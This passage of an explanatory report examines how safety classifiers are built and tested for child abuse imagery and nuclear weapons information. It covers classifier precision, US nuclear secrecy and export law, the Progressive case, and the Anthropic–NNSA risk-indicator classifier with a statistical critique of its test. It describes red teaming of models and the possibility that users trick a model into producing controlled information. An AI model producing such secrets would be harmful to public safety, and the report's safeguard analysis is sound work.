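The share of correct flags also varies between customers. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On a service where 1 upload in 1,000 is abuse, a million uploads would produce 900 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. If only 1 upload in 27,000 were abuse, there would be about 33 correct flags and still about 1,000 false ones. A precision figure measured on one service could therefore be far off for another.

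Contracts can make independent checks even harder to publish. Under Thorn's free, non-commercial licence for its classifier (Thorn, 2023), users may not disclose the classifier's outputs to anyone else without written permission. A researcher who found that the classifier performed badly on some group of children would apparently need Thorn's consent to publish the evidence. Thorn also supplies the software "as is", with no warranty of accuracy, and limits its total liability to $100. Paying customers may have different terms.

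A shared test would solve much of this problem, but Kale and colleagues note that even organizations with access to CSAM have no public benchmark for their classifiers. This is a frank admission, since half of the paper's lead authors work at Thorn, which supplies such classifiers. Nobody could lawfully publish the images, but a hotline could keep a secret test set, run each vendor's classifier on it and publish the scores. Kale and colleagues want governments to fund bodies such as NIST to set up public benchmarking of safety tools. Portnoff said on Pondering AI that people probably shouldn't "grade their own homework" in AI safety assessments generally.

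After a 2024 British government competition on detecting deepfakes, a Home Office unit created a reusable "gold standard" dataset for testing detectors, including those meant to find CSAM, according to the DSIT review. A similar dataset for commercial classifiers would need regular updates, because a fixed collection of older photographs would show little about how they handle the latest AI-generated images.

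### What the AI company still has to do

A provider that buys a classifier from a vendor is still legally required to report and preserve the apparent CSAM it finds. OpenAI advises developers to register with NCMEC or a local hotline before they need to report anything, decide who reviews flags and who handles urgent cases, and keep records that can help investigators. The provider also has to train and support its reviewers, who will see some of the worst material on its service.

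The company chooses the threshold too. A high threshold may suit a firm with two reviewers, but it will let more abuse material through. The vendor can explain the trade-off, but it doesn't know how many flags the company can handle or how much abuse material its users upload.

A developer needs a plan before it scans scraped training data, because the classifier may find illegal images and the developer may not have the legal protection that providers have. Thorn's *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, a submission to NIST, recommends getting legal advice, writing procedures for removing and reporting the material, and training the staff involved.

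The company must also keep checking whether the classifier works on its own products. Thorn's *Protect your AI model from misuse* (2025) recommends regularly testing detection systems on new models' outputs. For an image generator in the United States, the legal limits on red teaming rule out the most direct test, so the company has to rely on lawful substitutes and real users' attempts to generate abuse material.

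## Secrecy and export law on nuclear weapons information

A company can start building a nuclear classifier without anyone's permission. Its staff may read physics textbooks, histories of the Manhattan Project and declassified reports, and write prompts and answers based on them. The Atomic Energy Act, the main law on nuclear secrets, doesn't punish people merely for having a secret, whereas the abuse-image laws punish knowing possession.

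The company can't tell which of its examples are secret, and the people who know generally aren't allowed to say. If it gets security clearances and builds the classifier with those people's help, the classifier may be too secret to run on the company's own servers.

### Restricted Data and the "born secret" idea

Congress created the legal category of Restricted Data in 1946. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, the law continued the strict controls of the wartime bomb project. The current definition comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, at section 2014(y) of Title 42 of the U.S. Code. The Energy Department repeats it in the eCFR's *Introduction* to its classification rules (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations). Restricted Data means "all data concerning":

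- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, which broadly means plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

The definition of Restricted Data excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. It doesn't require a government author or an official stamp, so information could be secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that most classified information becomes secret when an official acts, while Restricted Data is secret from the start, even if someone works it out alone. Their example is John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public sources in 1976. By their account, the government classified his work.

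Read literally, the definition of Restricted Data (RD) would cover much ordinary reactor engineering. The department applies a narrower test to new information, set out in the eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*. To classify information, officials must reasonably expect that releasing it would cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". They consider whether it is already widely known, whether it would help another country or a terrorist group, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. They can't classify it if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, or if the purpose is to hide a mistake or restrain competition.

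Under the rules, officials start by presuming that detailed weapon designs are Restricted Data and that basic science, most civilian reactor technology and general descriptions of how nuclear materials are made are unclassified. A classifier team can do a lot of work within the presumptively unclassified subjects, though the presumption does not settle whether any particular fact is classified.

The rules are less clear about information from a private company. One provision presumes that new information within the definition is classified until the department's Director of Classification decides. Another allows only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to classify privately generated information, and they must do so personally and in writing. The department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal what the information is.

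An AI company could argue that nothing its staff or its models write is Restricted Data until the Secretary signs a decision saying so. The department could answer that it needs a new decision only for new information. The rules define information as facts or knowledge, not as the document that contains them, so a secret already in government files would stay secret when a private person rediscovered it. The department's reading seems better for rediscovered secrets, and the company's argument is stronger for information the government never had. No court has decided the question.

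### Other kinds of protected information

Most government secrets are National Security Information, which officials classify under an executive order. An official must decide that the information needs protection, and documents are marked to show their status. The order applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials can't classify a private analyst's own essay about submarine fleets just because they object to it. This classification can expire on a set date, whereas Restricted Data is never declassified automatically.

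Under 42 U.S.C. § 2168, the Energy Secretary can restrict even unclassified information about the design and security of nuclear facilities, and about weapon designs that the government has declassified. The Secretary must find that spreading the information would significantly increase the likelihood of illegal weapons production, theft or sabotage, and must impose only the minimum restrictions needed. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $100,000.

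The department calls this material unclassified controlled nuclear information. Its rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information*, describe it as "unclassified Government information". A company that receives such a document from a government laboratory therefore can't assume it may put it in a training set, even though the document isn't marked "secret". A company that writes its own questions from library books is probably outside these rules.

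| Category | How information enters it | Can a private company's own work fall into it? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | It fits the definition in the Atomic Energy Act | Yes, but the department's rules call for a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary |
| National Security Information | An official classifies it under an executive order | Generally not, unless the company produces it for the government |
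| Unclassified controlled nuclear information | The Energy Department restricts it under section 2168 | Probably not |

### The offences and the injunction power

Title 42 of the U.S. Code sets out the offences of communicating and acquiring Restricted Data. Section 2277 adds a lesser offence for people connected to the government.

| Section | Conduct | Who can commit it | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
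|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone who has it | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
| 2274(b) | Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone who has it | Reason to believe that someone will use it for either of those ends | 10 years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| 2275 | Acquiring Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
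| 2277 | Communicating Restricted Data to an unauthorized person | Current and former federal employees, contractors, licensees and their staff | Knowing or having reason to believe that it is Restricted Data and that the recipient is unauthorized | $12,500 fine |

None of these sections makes possession alone a crime, so a company that discovers a nuclear secret in its training data has not broken them by having it there. But Congress left other laws in force, including the Espionage Act, which can punish people who wilfully keep national defence information they have no right to hold. A company that knowingly kept a secret would therefore be taking a larger risk than one that never noticed it.

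Section 2277 carries only a small fine, but it may cover many AI companies. It applies to contractors of any federal agency, so a company that sells a chatbot to the Treasury fits the wording even if it has never done nuclear work. The government wouldn't have to prove intent to cause harm. The section also covers "whoever conspires to communicate or to receive" Restricted Data, which could include a company that persuades a retired weapons scientist to help write test questions. These are inferences from the text, not court holdings.

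The government can also try to stop a disclosure before it happens. Under section 2280 of the U.S. Code, the Attorney General may ask a court for an order against anyone who is violating or about to violate the Act or its regulations. The section has no mental element of its own, but the government still has to show a violation. If it relies on section 2274(b), for instance, it has to show that the defendant had reason to believe the data would cause harm. To get a preliminary injunction, the government has to show that it is reasonably likely to succeed and that it will suffer irreparable harm without the order, which is easier than proving a crime beyond reasonable doubt. The court also weighs the public interest and the possible harm to each side. For a company whose chatbot appeared to be giving out weapons secrets, an order to take it offline is a more realistic threat than prison.

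### The *Progressive* case

The government made its main attempt to use these powers against a private publisher in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Zhang and Henderson say he interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and relied on publicly available information.

On February 27 the magazine sent the article to the department and asked it to verify the technical details. Two officials concluded that a significant part was Restricted Data. The department offered to help rewrite those passages, but the magazine said it would publish, and the government sued the next day.

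The magazine argued that the information was already public, so its editors had no reason to believe that printing it would harm anyone. The government replied that a core of the article had never been published, and that facts from public sources could become dangerous when combined. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb, swore that the public literature did not contain the design ideas in the article.

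In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) granted a preliminary injunction. He found that Morland's article contained important concepts he could not find in public sources. Where the facts were public, he gave weight to the skill Morland needed to recognize the relevant ones and put them together. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one faster.

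Warren admitted that he might be wrong and compared the two possible mistakes. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly letting it publish could lead to nuclear war. He also held that publishing in a magazine counts as "communicating" under section 2274 and that the section is not too vague to enforce.

Warren discussed the editors' state of mind only briefly. The magazine's editor had sworn that publication would benefit the country, but Warren found that the defendants had reason to believe it would cause harm. Zhang and Henderson take him to have inferred the mental element from the danger of the information. Their reading is fair, but officials had also told the editors twice that the article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would help foreign nations. An AI company whose model unexpectedly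 produced a secret would have had no such notice.

Warren expected the case to reach the Supreme Court. Instead, other newspapers published the information and the government gave up, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's October 1 record of the appeal, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), consists of one word, "dismissed". The article appeared that November.

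Because of the dismissal, no appeals court decided whether the First Amendment lets Congress make a private person's own ideas secret, or whether public facts can become Restricted Data when someone combines them. No court decided how much a defendant must know to be convicted. Warren's ruling was a preliminary decision by one trial judge and doesn't bind other courts. He also said he would have granted the injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act, so the case is weak evidence of what the Act can do alone.

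By going to court, the government revealed that Morland had got something important right. It risks a similar disclosure whenever a company building a classifier asks whether a model's answer is a real secret.

### Export control and foreign employees

A fact can be unclassified and still be illegal to share with a foreigner without permission. Three sets of US rules could apply to nuclear information:

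- **10 CFR Part 810**, from the Energy Department, covers help with foreign nuclear activities, including the transfer of technology for reactors, enrichment and reprocessing. Some transfers have general permission, and others need specific approval. Approval under Part 810 does not allow anyone to share classified information.
- **The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)**, from the State Department, cover technical data about military items, including some related to nuclear weapons.
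- **The Export Administration Regulations (EAR)**, from the Commerce Department, cover "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses.

Under all three, a company can export information without sending it abroad. If an engineer from India works in a company's San Francisco office on a temporary visa, showing her controlled technology can count as an export to India, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents generally don't count as foreign for this purpose. These rules can affect even a classifier team that works in one room, because AI companies employ many foreign engineers and anyone with the password can open a shared folder of test questions.

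Export controls largely exempt published information, but the exemptions differ. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that the ITAR exempts information that has reached the public through listed channels, such as bookshops, libraries and certain university research. The EAR exemption is broader and includes public websites. Part 810 also exempts publicly available information and the results of fundamental research. A team that copies facts from a published textbook is therefore well protected under export law. However, these exemptions don't declassify information, so a leaked weapons secret on a public website could still be Restricted Data.

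Text that a model writes is harder to classify under export law. Just Security argues that the law applies to information based on its content, regardless of who or what wrote it, so an AI answer can be controlled technical data. It adds that an answer to one user is not "published", and that a model may combine public facts into something that no publication contains. On this view, the company that runs the model is the exporter and could face civil penalties even if a user tricked the model. The wording of the rules supports this argument strongly, but when Just Security wrote, neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had given authoritative guidance on the question.

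The Law Reform Institute, working with a former analyst of military export classifications, tested models from four leading American developers by asking them straightforward questions. Every model produced information that would likely count as controlled under the ITAR in at least one category. The institute didn't disclose the categories, so the result does not show that any model produced nuclear information.

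In 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign person, including the company's own foreign staff, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company cut off access for American users as well, though it has since released newer versions. Officials were mainly worried about hacking, but they could use the same powers if they thought a model's nuclear safeguards had failed.

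Companies can manage the risk from their own employees with what Just Security calls a Technology Control Plan, which universities and defence firms already use. The company screens staff, restricts access to files, trains people in the rules and logs their queries to internal models. For a nuclear classifier, this could mean withholding the test set from some of the engineers otherwise best placed to improve the classifier.

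### Writing and combining questions from public sources

Suppose a company asks three physicists who have never held a security clearance to write 5,000 nuclear questions, some dangerous and some harmless, using only a university library. The Atomic Energy Act does not forbid them to read or take notes, and much of their material will be on subjects that the Energy Department presumes are unclassified.

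The questions could still contain classified information. Under the eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, an unauthorized release does not automatically declassify information, so a physicist could copy a leaked fact from an old book without knowing it was still classified. Prosecutors would then struggle to prove an offence, because a person writing questions for a safety filter has no intent to help a foreign power and little reason to expect that anyone will use the answers for harm. No court has ruled on such a case, but this is a fairly safe inference from the statute's mental elements.

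The company takes on more risk if it publishes the questions, for example as a benchmark for other developers. Under the department's rules in the eCFR, a person must have the department review any material that potentially contains Restricted Data before releasing it to the public. The rules define "person" to include corporations, so this requirement appears to cover an AI company. The consequences of ignoring it are less clear. The penalties listed for most violations are administrative, such as reprimand or dismissal, which suit the department's own staff but not a private publisher.

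A collection of information can also be more sensitive than any single item in it. Under the rules, officials can classify a document because it connects unclassified facts in a revealing way (association). They can also classify a large body of unclassified material if its "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value (compilation). A good training set is selected, arranged and fairly complete by design. A file of 5,000 questions with correct answers, sorted by topic and graded by danger, might be much more useful to a weapons programme than the source documents.

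It is settled that the government can classify documents within its own system by association or compilation. Extending that power to a private company's dataset is an inference, though the *Progressive* case supports it. The company could reduce the risk by leaving answers out of the dataset. A classifier that screens prompts can be trained on questions alone, but one that screens a model's outputs needs example answers, so it is harder to build without assembling sensitive material.

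### Asking an expert whether an answer is right

Physicists without clearances can write plausible answers, but they may not know which ones would work in a real weapon. A company would want to ask someone who has worked on weapons. But the department's rules forbid people with access to Restricted Data to confirm whether suspected secrets in the open literature are classified, or to confirm or expand on their technical accuracy. According to the rules, commenting can do more damage than the original publication, because readers learn which of many claims are true.

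This rule applies directly to the simplest kind of labelling. If a weapons scientist marked 400 answers "correct" and 600 "incorrect", the company would have a list of 400 confirmed answers. Each answer might have come from a public website, but the marks would be new information. Marking only the wrong answers would have the same effect, because the company could infer that the rest were right. Labelling a conversation only as "about weapons design" reveals much less, but an expert with access would still need the department's approval to be sure that a set of such labels was unclassified.

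Although the rule on commenting refers to people with access, section 2277 expressly covers former government employees and contractors. A retired scientist who knowingly confirmed a secret to an uncleared company could commit an offence under that section without wishing anyone harm. It is an inference that putting a tick beside an answer counts as "communicating" Restricted Data, but an easy one to accept, because the company learns something from the tick that it didn't know.

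An independent physicist who has never had access to classified information is in a much better legal position. She may say that an answer looks right to her, because she is using her own judgement and not confirming a secret she learned from the government. That also makes her opinion less useful to the company.

### When a model produces a secret unprompted

A model trained only on public text might combine facts into something the government considers secret, even if the user asked a harmless question. Zhang and Henderson think there is a "high chance" that the output would legally count as communicating Restricted Data. They rely on the *Progressive* case, where the judge gave weight to how Morland had combined public facts.

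They also argue that AI companies may have "reason to believe" that such output would cause harm, because the companies keep warning about it. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that its models were getting substantially closer to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons. A prosecutor could use such a warning as evidence, though it would be odd if warning the public made a company easier to prosecute.

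Their argument is stronger for an injunction than for a conviction. Section 2274(b) requires reason to believe that someone "will" use the data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and a general warning about future models falls short of that. The company might not know that the output was true, let alone secret. Once an official or an employee had identified a particular answer as a likely secret, the company would have much less excuse for letting the model repeat it.

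Zhang and Henderson suggest that the weights of an openly released model could also be "born secret" if the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from them. They suggest that perhaps only the outputs would be secret if the company keeps the weights private and can filter the answers. This distinction makes sense for the offences, which punish communication, but it fits the department's classification rules less well. Those rules define classified matter as anything that "contains or reveals" classified information, and a filter doesn't change what the weights contain. No court or published rule has settled the status of model weights.

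If Zhang and Henderson are right, a nuclear classifier helps the company as well as the public, because blocking answers that contain secrets supports the company's legal argument that its private model doesn't communicate Restricted Data.

An employee who sees a suspicious answer during testing does not commit an offence under the Atomic Energy Act by having it on screen, but emailing it to twenty colleagues to ask whether it looks real could count as a communication under the Act. The Department of Energy's rules require potentially secret material to be protected at its highest likely classification until someone reviews it, and an ordinary AI company has no approved system for storing secrets. The company can stop people from copying the answer, limit who sees it and ask the department's Office of Classification how to send it securely. Even then, the department may be unwilling to tell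 an uncleared company whether the answer was correct.

### Clearances and need to know

The government can let company staff see Restricted Data if they have clearances. A clearance requires a background investigation and, normally, US citizenship. The Energy Department's Q clearance can give access to all levels of Restricted Data, while its L clearance covers only the lowest level, Confidential. Staff must also complete training in the classification rules before they get access.

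The company also needs a facility clearance. The government examines its security, its senior managers and any foreign ownership or influence, and this last check could be a problem for an AI company with large overseas investors. Holding classified files on site also requires approved rooms and computers. Sending a few cleared employees to a government laboratory is therefore often easier than keeping classified files in the company's own offices.

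To see classified information, a person needs both a clearance and a work-related reason, known as a need to know. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2163, the Defense Department can arrange access for its contractors' employees, but only to Restricted Data "required in the performance" of their duties. An engineer with a clearance for a Pentagon logistics project could not use it to collect weapon designs for a commercial chatbot's filter. The government would have to decide that building the filter was itself a good enough reason for access.

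A company's foreign offices are harder to include in a cleared project. The Atomic Energy Act bars exchanges of Restricted Data with other nations except under formal agreements. Agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation can't cover weapon designs, but the President can authorize exchanges of weapons data with a country that has made substantial progress in developing its own weapons. These arrangements are between governments, so a British engineer in an AI company's London office can't join a cleared project merely because Britain is an ally.

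Clearances also restrict what staff can say and write. Cleared staff can no longer comment freely on suspected secrets in public sources, and they must submit anything they write that might contain Restricted Data for review. An engineer who used to discuss a physics website with the classifier team may have to stop after gaining access. A company would be sensible to keep separate teams, with uncleared staff working from public sources and cleared staff working with the government.

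### Why a cleared company might be unable to use its classifier

Suppose the company overcomes these barriers, and ten cleared engineers train a classifier on secret documents inside an approved facility. Tests show it works very well. The company then wants to copy the weights to its commercial data centres, where uncleared staff maintain the machines and millions of people send prompts over the internet.

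If a classifier's weights are classified, an AI company can't keep them on its computers, because neither the computers nor the people who run them are authorized to hold secrets. It is uncertain whether weights trained on secrets are classified. Such training doesn't automatically mean that the weights "contain or reveal" any secrets, and a classifier produces only a score. But models can memorize parts of their training data, and someone able to query the classifier freely might learn from its scores which public claims the government considers accurate or sensitive.

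The company couldn't resolve the doubt on its own. The department's rules require a trained official or contractor, working from approved guidance, to decide whether material contains Restricted Data. If no guidance covers the material, the Director of Classification has to decide, and everyone must protect it as at least Secret in the meantime. The Director has 30 days to say whether existing guidance applies and 90 days to report the result of a new determination. These deadlines suit a document that stays the same, but a company may retrain its classifier every few weeks, and each version is a new file that could contain different memorized information. The department could approve a training method instead of each file, but it would first need to be confident that the method never leaves secrets in the classifier.

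The company could instead keep the classifier on secure computers and send its users' conversations there for checking. Copying ordinary conversations into a classified system is allowed, but before the results could come back out, someone would have to make sure they revealed nothing secret. This might work for a weekly sample of suspicious conversations, but it would be far too slow to stop an answer before the user reads it.

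It is more practical for officials to remove the secrets before the company trains anything, as the NNSA did when it gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators. Uncleared engineers can train a classifier on such material, and the company can run the classifier on its ordinary servers, as long as the government has approved the material for that use.

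## How nuclear classifiers are built with government laboratories

Anthropic and the NNSA built the best-documented nuclear classifier by dividing the work. Government specialists tested Claude in a place where they could discuss weapons secrets, then gave Anthropic guidance that its staff were allowed to receive. Anthropic used that guidance to build the classifier, which runs on its own servers.

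### From red teaming to risk indicators

Anthropic says its formal partnership with the NNSA began in February 2024. Testing started that April with Claude 3 Sonnet and later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Amazon Web Services helped prepare the model for government use. Anthropic believed the testing was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

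The secure environment matters because a weapons specialist's questions can be as sensitive as the model's answers. A realistic question might reveal a secret, and marking an answer correct might confirm one. On an approved system, testers can ask any question and record exactly why an answer worries them.

Those records stay with the government. The NNSA gives Anthropic "only high-level metrics and guidance", and the company doesn't publish the results. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic said it ran no nuclear evaluations of its own. It therefore depended on the NNSA to judge how much its models could help someone build a weapon.

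After a year of red teaming, the NNSA wrote its list of risk indicators, which distinguish conversations that may concern weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. An indicator can describe a suspicious conversation without including the secret information that makes the conversation dangerous.

### Building the classifier and checking its labels

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list of indicators into a classifier, but the company hasn't explained how. It could have given a model the indicators as a written policy to apply, or used them to generate training examples. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to train and test the classifier.

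Anthropic describes the checking as a cycle:

1. The NNSA supplied example prompts.
2. Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of synthetic prompts, some concerning and some benign, each with an expected label.
3. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the NNSA the results.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores agreed with the expected labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

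In this arrangement, the NNSA's experts only had to confirm whether a conversation was harmful or benign. Telling the company whether a technical claim about weapons was true would have been much harder to do lawfully.

Each side still had material that it could not show the other:

| Material | NNSA | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Classified weapons information | Yes | No |
| Detailed red-teaming results | Yes | High-level metrics and guidance only |
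| Risk indicators | Yes | Yes |
| Synthetic prompts and the classifier's scores | Yes | Yes |
| Users' conversations | No | Yes |

The synthetic prompts were the only test cases that both sides could discuss freely. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that the company generated them rather than using real conversations, to protect users' privacy (*Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*).

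This solved the legal problem but left a gap in the evidence, because the NNSA specialists who knew nuclear weapons secrets didn't see what users typed. Anthropic's staff could read the conversations, but without knowing the secrets, they might miss a dangerous question asked in an unusual way that a specialist might recognize immediately.

### What the 2025 test measured

Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025 with results from a preliminary test on more than 300 synthetic prompts. It reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

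Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the numbers of harmful and benign prompts, but the three percentages are enough to calculate the proportions. There were no false positives, so every error was a missed harmful prompt. These errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 / 5.2). In a set of 300, that would be about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 benign ones.

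The overall accuracy of 96.2% depends on the mix of harmful and benign prompts. With equal numbers of each, the classifier would have been 97.4% accurate.

About 80 benign prompts are also too few to show that false positives are rare. A classifier with a true false positive rate of 3.7% would still flag none of 80 benign prompts about 5% of the time (0.963^80 ≈ 0.05). At 95% confidence, then, the result is consistent with any false positive rate up to about 3.7%. Anthropic therefore overstated the result when it wrote that the test suggested the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

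The detection rate is based on more examples, about 220 harmful prompts. A result of 94.8% is consistent with a true rate between about 91% and 97%, provided the prompts resemble those the classifier will receive in use. They probably don't resemble them closely. Anthropic says the synthetic data contained clear examples of harmful and benign conversations, while real traffic was "more complex and surprising". Someone trying to hide a weapons project would presumably avoid writing clearly harmful prompts.

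Repeated testing may also have inflated the score, because engineers who refine a classifier after each round of feedback can end up fitting it to the test prompts. The usual remedy is to keep a separate set of prompts for the final measurement, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did.

### Why most flags could be wrong

False positives matter far more in ordinary traffic than in the test, because very few users are trying to develop a nuclear weapon. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. Both numbers are assumptions, not figures from Anthropic.

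A million conversations would then include 100 harmful ones, and a classifier with a 94.8% detection rate would catch about 95 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations. Fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

The result changes a great deal with the false positive rate:

| Assumed false positive rate | False flags per million conversations | Share of flags that are correct |
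|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | About 37,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 49% |

All four rates are consistent with the 2025 test. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than 0.01%, Anthropic would have needed about 30,000 benign conversations with no false flags. It could collect these from its own traffic without help from the NNSA, since almost all of its users' conversations are harmless.

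The true rate across all of Claude's traffic is probably well below 3.7%. Most people ask about topics such as recipes or computer code, which a nuclear classifier should easily recognize as harmless. The difficult cases are the small share of conversations about reactors, radiation treatment or arms control. But harmful conversations may also be much rarer than 1 in 10,000, which would bring the share of correct flags back down.

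It is acceptable for most flags to be wrong in a first stage of screening, but not if every flag closes an account or leads to a report to the authorities, because nearly all the people affected would be innocent.

### Live traffic and news from the Middle East

Anthropic deployed the classifier on an unspecified percentage of Claude's traffic and described it as an experimental addition to its safeguards. Partial coverage limits the protection it can give, because it can't flag conversations it doesn't monitor.

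In the live trial, the classifier soon made a kind of mistake that it had not made in the synthetic test. It flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons in the news. Anthropic corrected these flags with what it calls hierarchical summarization, in which a system reviews several flagged conversations together. The added context showed that people were discussing current affairs.

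Grouping would help because one person asking how close a country is to building a bomb might look suspicious, but hundreds of people asking about the same country in the same week have probably been reading the news. In the example above, if a second check cleared 99% of the false flags and kept every correct one, about 100 false flags and 95 correct ones would remain, so nearly half would be correct.

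Grouping takes time, however, so it suits later review better than stopping an answer as the model writes it. It could also hide a real attempt among many innocent questions on the same subject. Anthropic doesn't report how many conversations the classifier flagged, how many flags were overturned based on the summaries, or whether any conversation was cleared by mistake.

The best evidence that the classifier works outside the original test comes from Anthropic's red teamers. Some of them were running routine tests on Claude when the nuclear classifier flagged their prompts as potentially harmful. They didn't know the company had deployed it, so they had no reason to tailor their prompts to it. But their prompts were deliberately concerning, and Anthropic doesn't say how many they tried. The episode shows that the classifier can catch an unfamiliar harmful prompt, but not how often it misses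 one.

### Does the classifier address a real danger?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that Anthropic has focused too much on possible future catastrophes since its first safety policy and should pay more attention to harm from current AI, including ordinary chatbot errors. People have already misused Claude for fraud and attempts to write malware, but nobody has publicly shown that a chatbot helped anyone build a nuclear weapon.

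Khlaaf's objection is about priorities, so it applies to the nuclear classifier only if building it takes resources from more urgent problems. Anthropic justifies the classifier by arguing that models are becoming more capable and that conversations about nuclear weapons are "rare but high-stakes". A company can reasonably guard against a rare disaster, especially if the safeguard is cheap. Anthropic hasn't published the classifier's cost, so it is hard to say how much other work it displaced.

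A more technical objection is that a model trained on public text has no weapons secrets to reveal. If so, a year of red teaming might find little, and a classifier built on the findings would protect against very little. This objection is serious for models that merely repeat their training text, but weaker for a model that can combine scattered public facts or solve engineering problems. The judge in the *Progressive* case had the same worry about a human writer. Even when a model has no dangerous information to give, a classifier can be useful because it may reveal that a user is trying to build a weapon.

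The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives some support to the sceptics. In its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), experts told the group that a malicious actor's main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material, not knowledge. The group suggested that improving security at nuclear sites might therefore do more good than focusing on what AI models can do.

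That conclusion fits terrorists better than governments, because a country with its own reactors or enrichment plants may already have the material but lack some of the expertise. The forum's experts were also discussing a partly different problem, the security of civilian nuclear sites, whereas the NNSA's indicators concern weapons development.

### Whether other companies adopted the method

Anthropic said in 2025 that it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum as a blueprint for other developers. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. That may be true of the software, but a company repeating the whole process would also need the NNSA to test its models, update the indicators and check its labels, and the agency has a limited number of specialists.

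In 2025, the forum held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, where experts warned that it is hard to make progress on weapons risks without extensive expertise and highly classified information. To avoid that problem, the forum decided to focus instead on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities.

This choice has its own difficulties. Information about how facilities protect themselves is often sensitive or classified too, and it can be hard to tell which knowledge is dangerous. Many risks at a nuclear plant resemble those at other important sites, so a classifier that looked for nuclear terms could miss a question about guards or computer networks.

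The Frontier Model Forum mentions classifiers as one possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's work, but doesn't report that any other member has adopted the method. It also plans to design tests that need no classified information. According to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page, the group publishes material on this subject only after expert review, because even a well-meant publication could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it. Another company could therefore be using a similar classifier without having announced it.

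OpenAI instead used unclassified, though potentially sensitive, information to test o1, a model it released in 2024, for nuclear risks. It recruited nine experts in radiological and nuclear subjects to question a version that it had not yet trained to refuse dangerous requests. Using unclassified information avoids the need for a secure government environment and lets the company study every answer. But experts restricted to such information can't tell the company whether an answer comes close to a real secret.

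More recent system cards give nuclear weapons less prominence. The opening summary of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rates the models on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, but not separately on nuclear risk.

Anthropic's reports have changed in a similar way. In February 2026 its main threshold for weapons risks covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By June, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the corresponding thresholds covered only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic gave Fable 5 new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and advanced AI development. It doesn't name the nuclear classifier, which may still be one of the standard safeguards, since the company doesn't list those in full.

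Anthropic's transparency page (Anthropic, 2026) has risk summaries for three models released in September and October 2026. These summaries likewise discuss chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the newest models, which are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have been through the same process. The omission doesn't show that the testing stopped, because the company had never published the NNSA's results.

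### The 2026 dispute with the federal government

When Axios first reported on the partnership, shortly after the 2024 election, it was unclear whether such testing would continue under President Trump. The NNSA continued the testing, and the two sides announced the classifier seven months after Trump took office.

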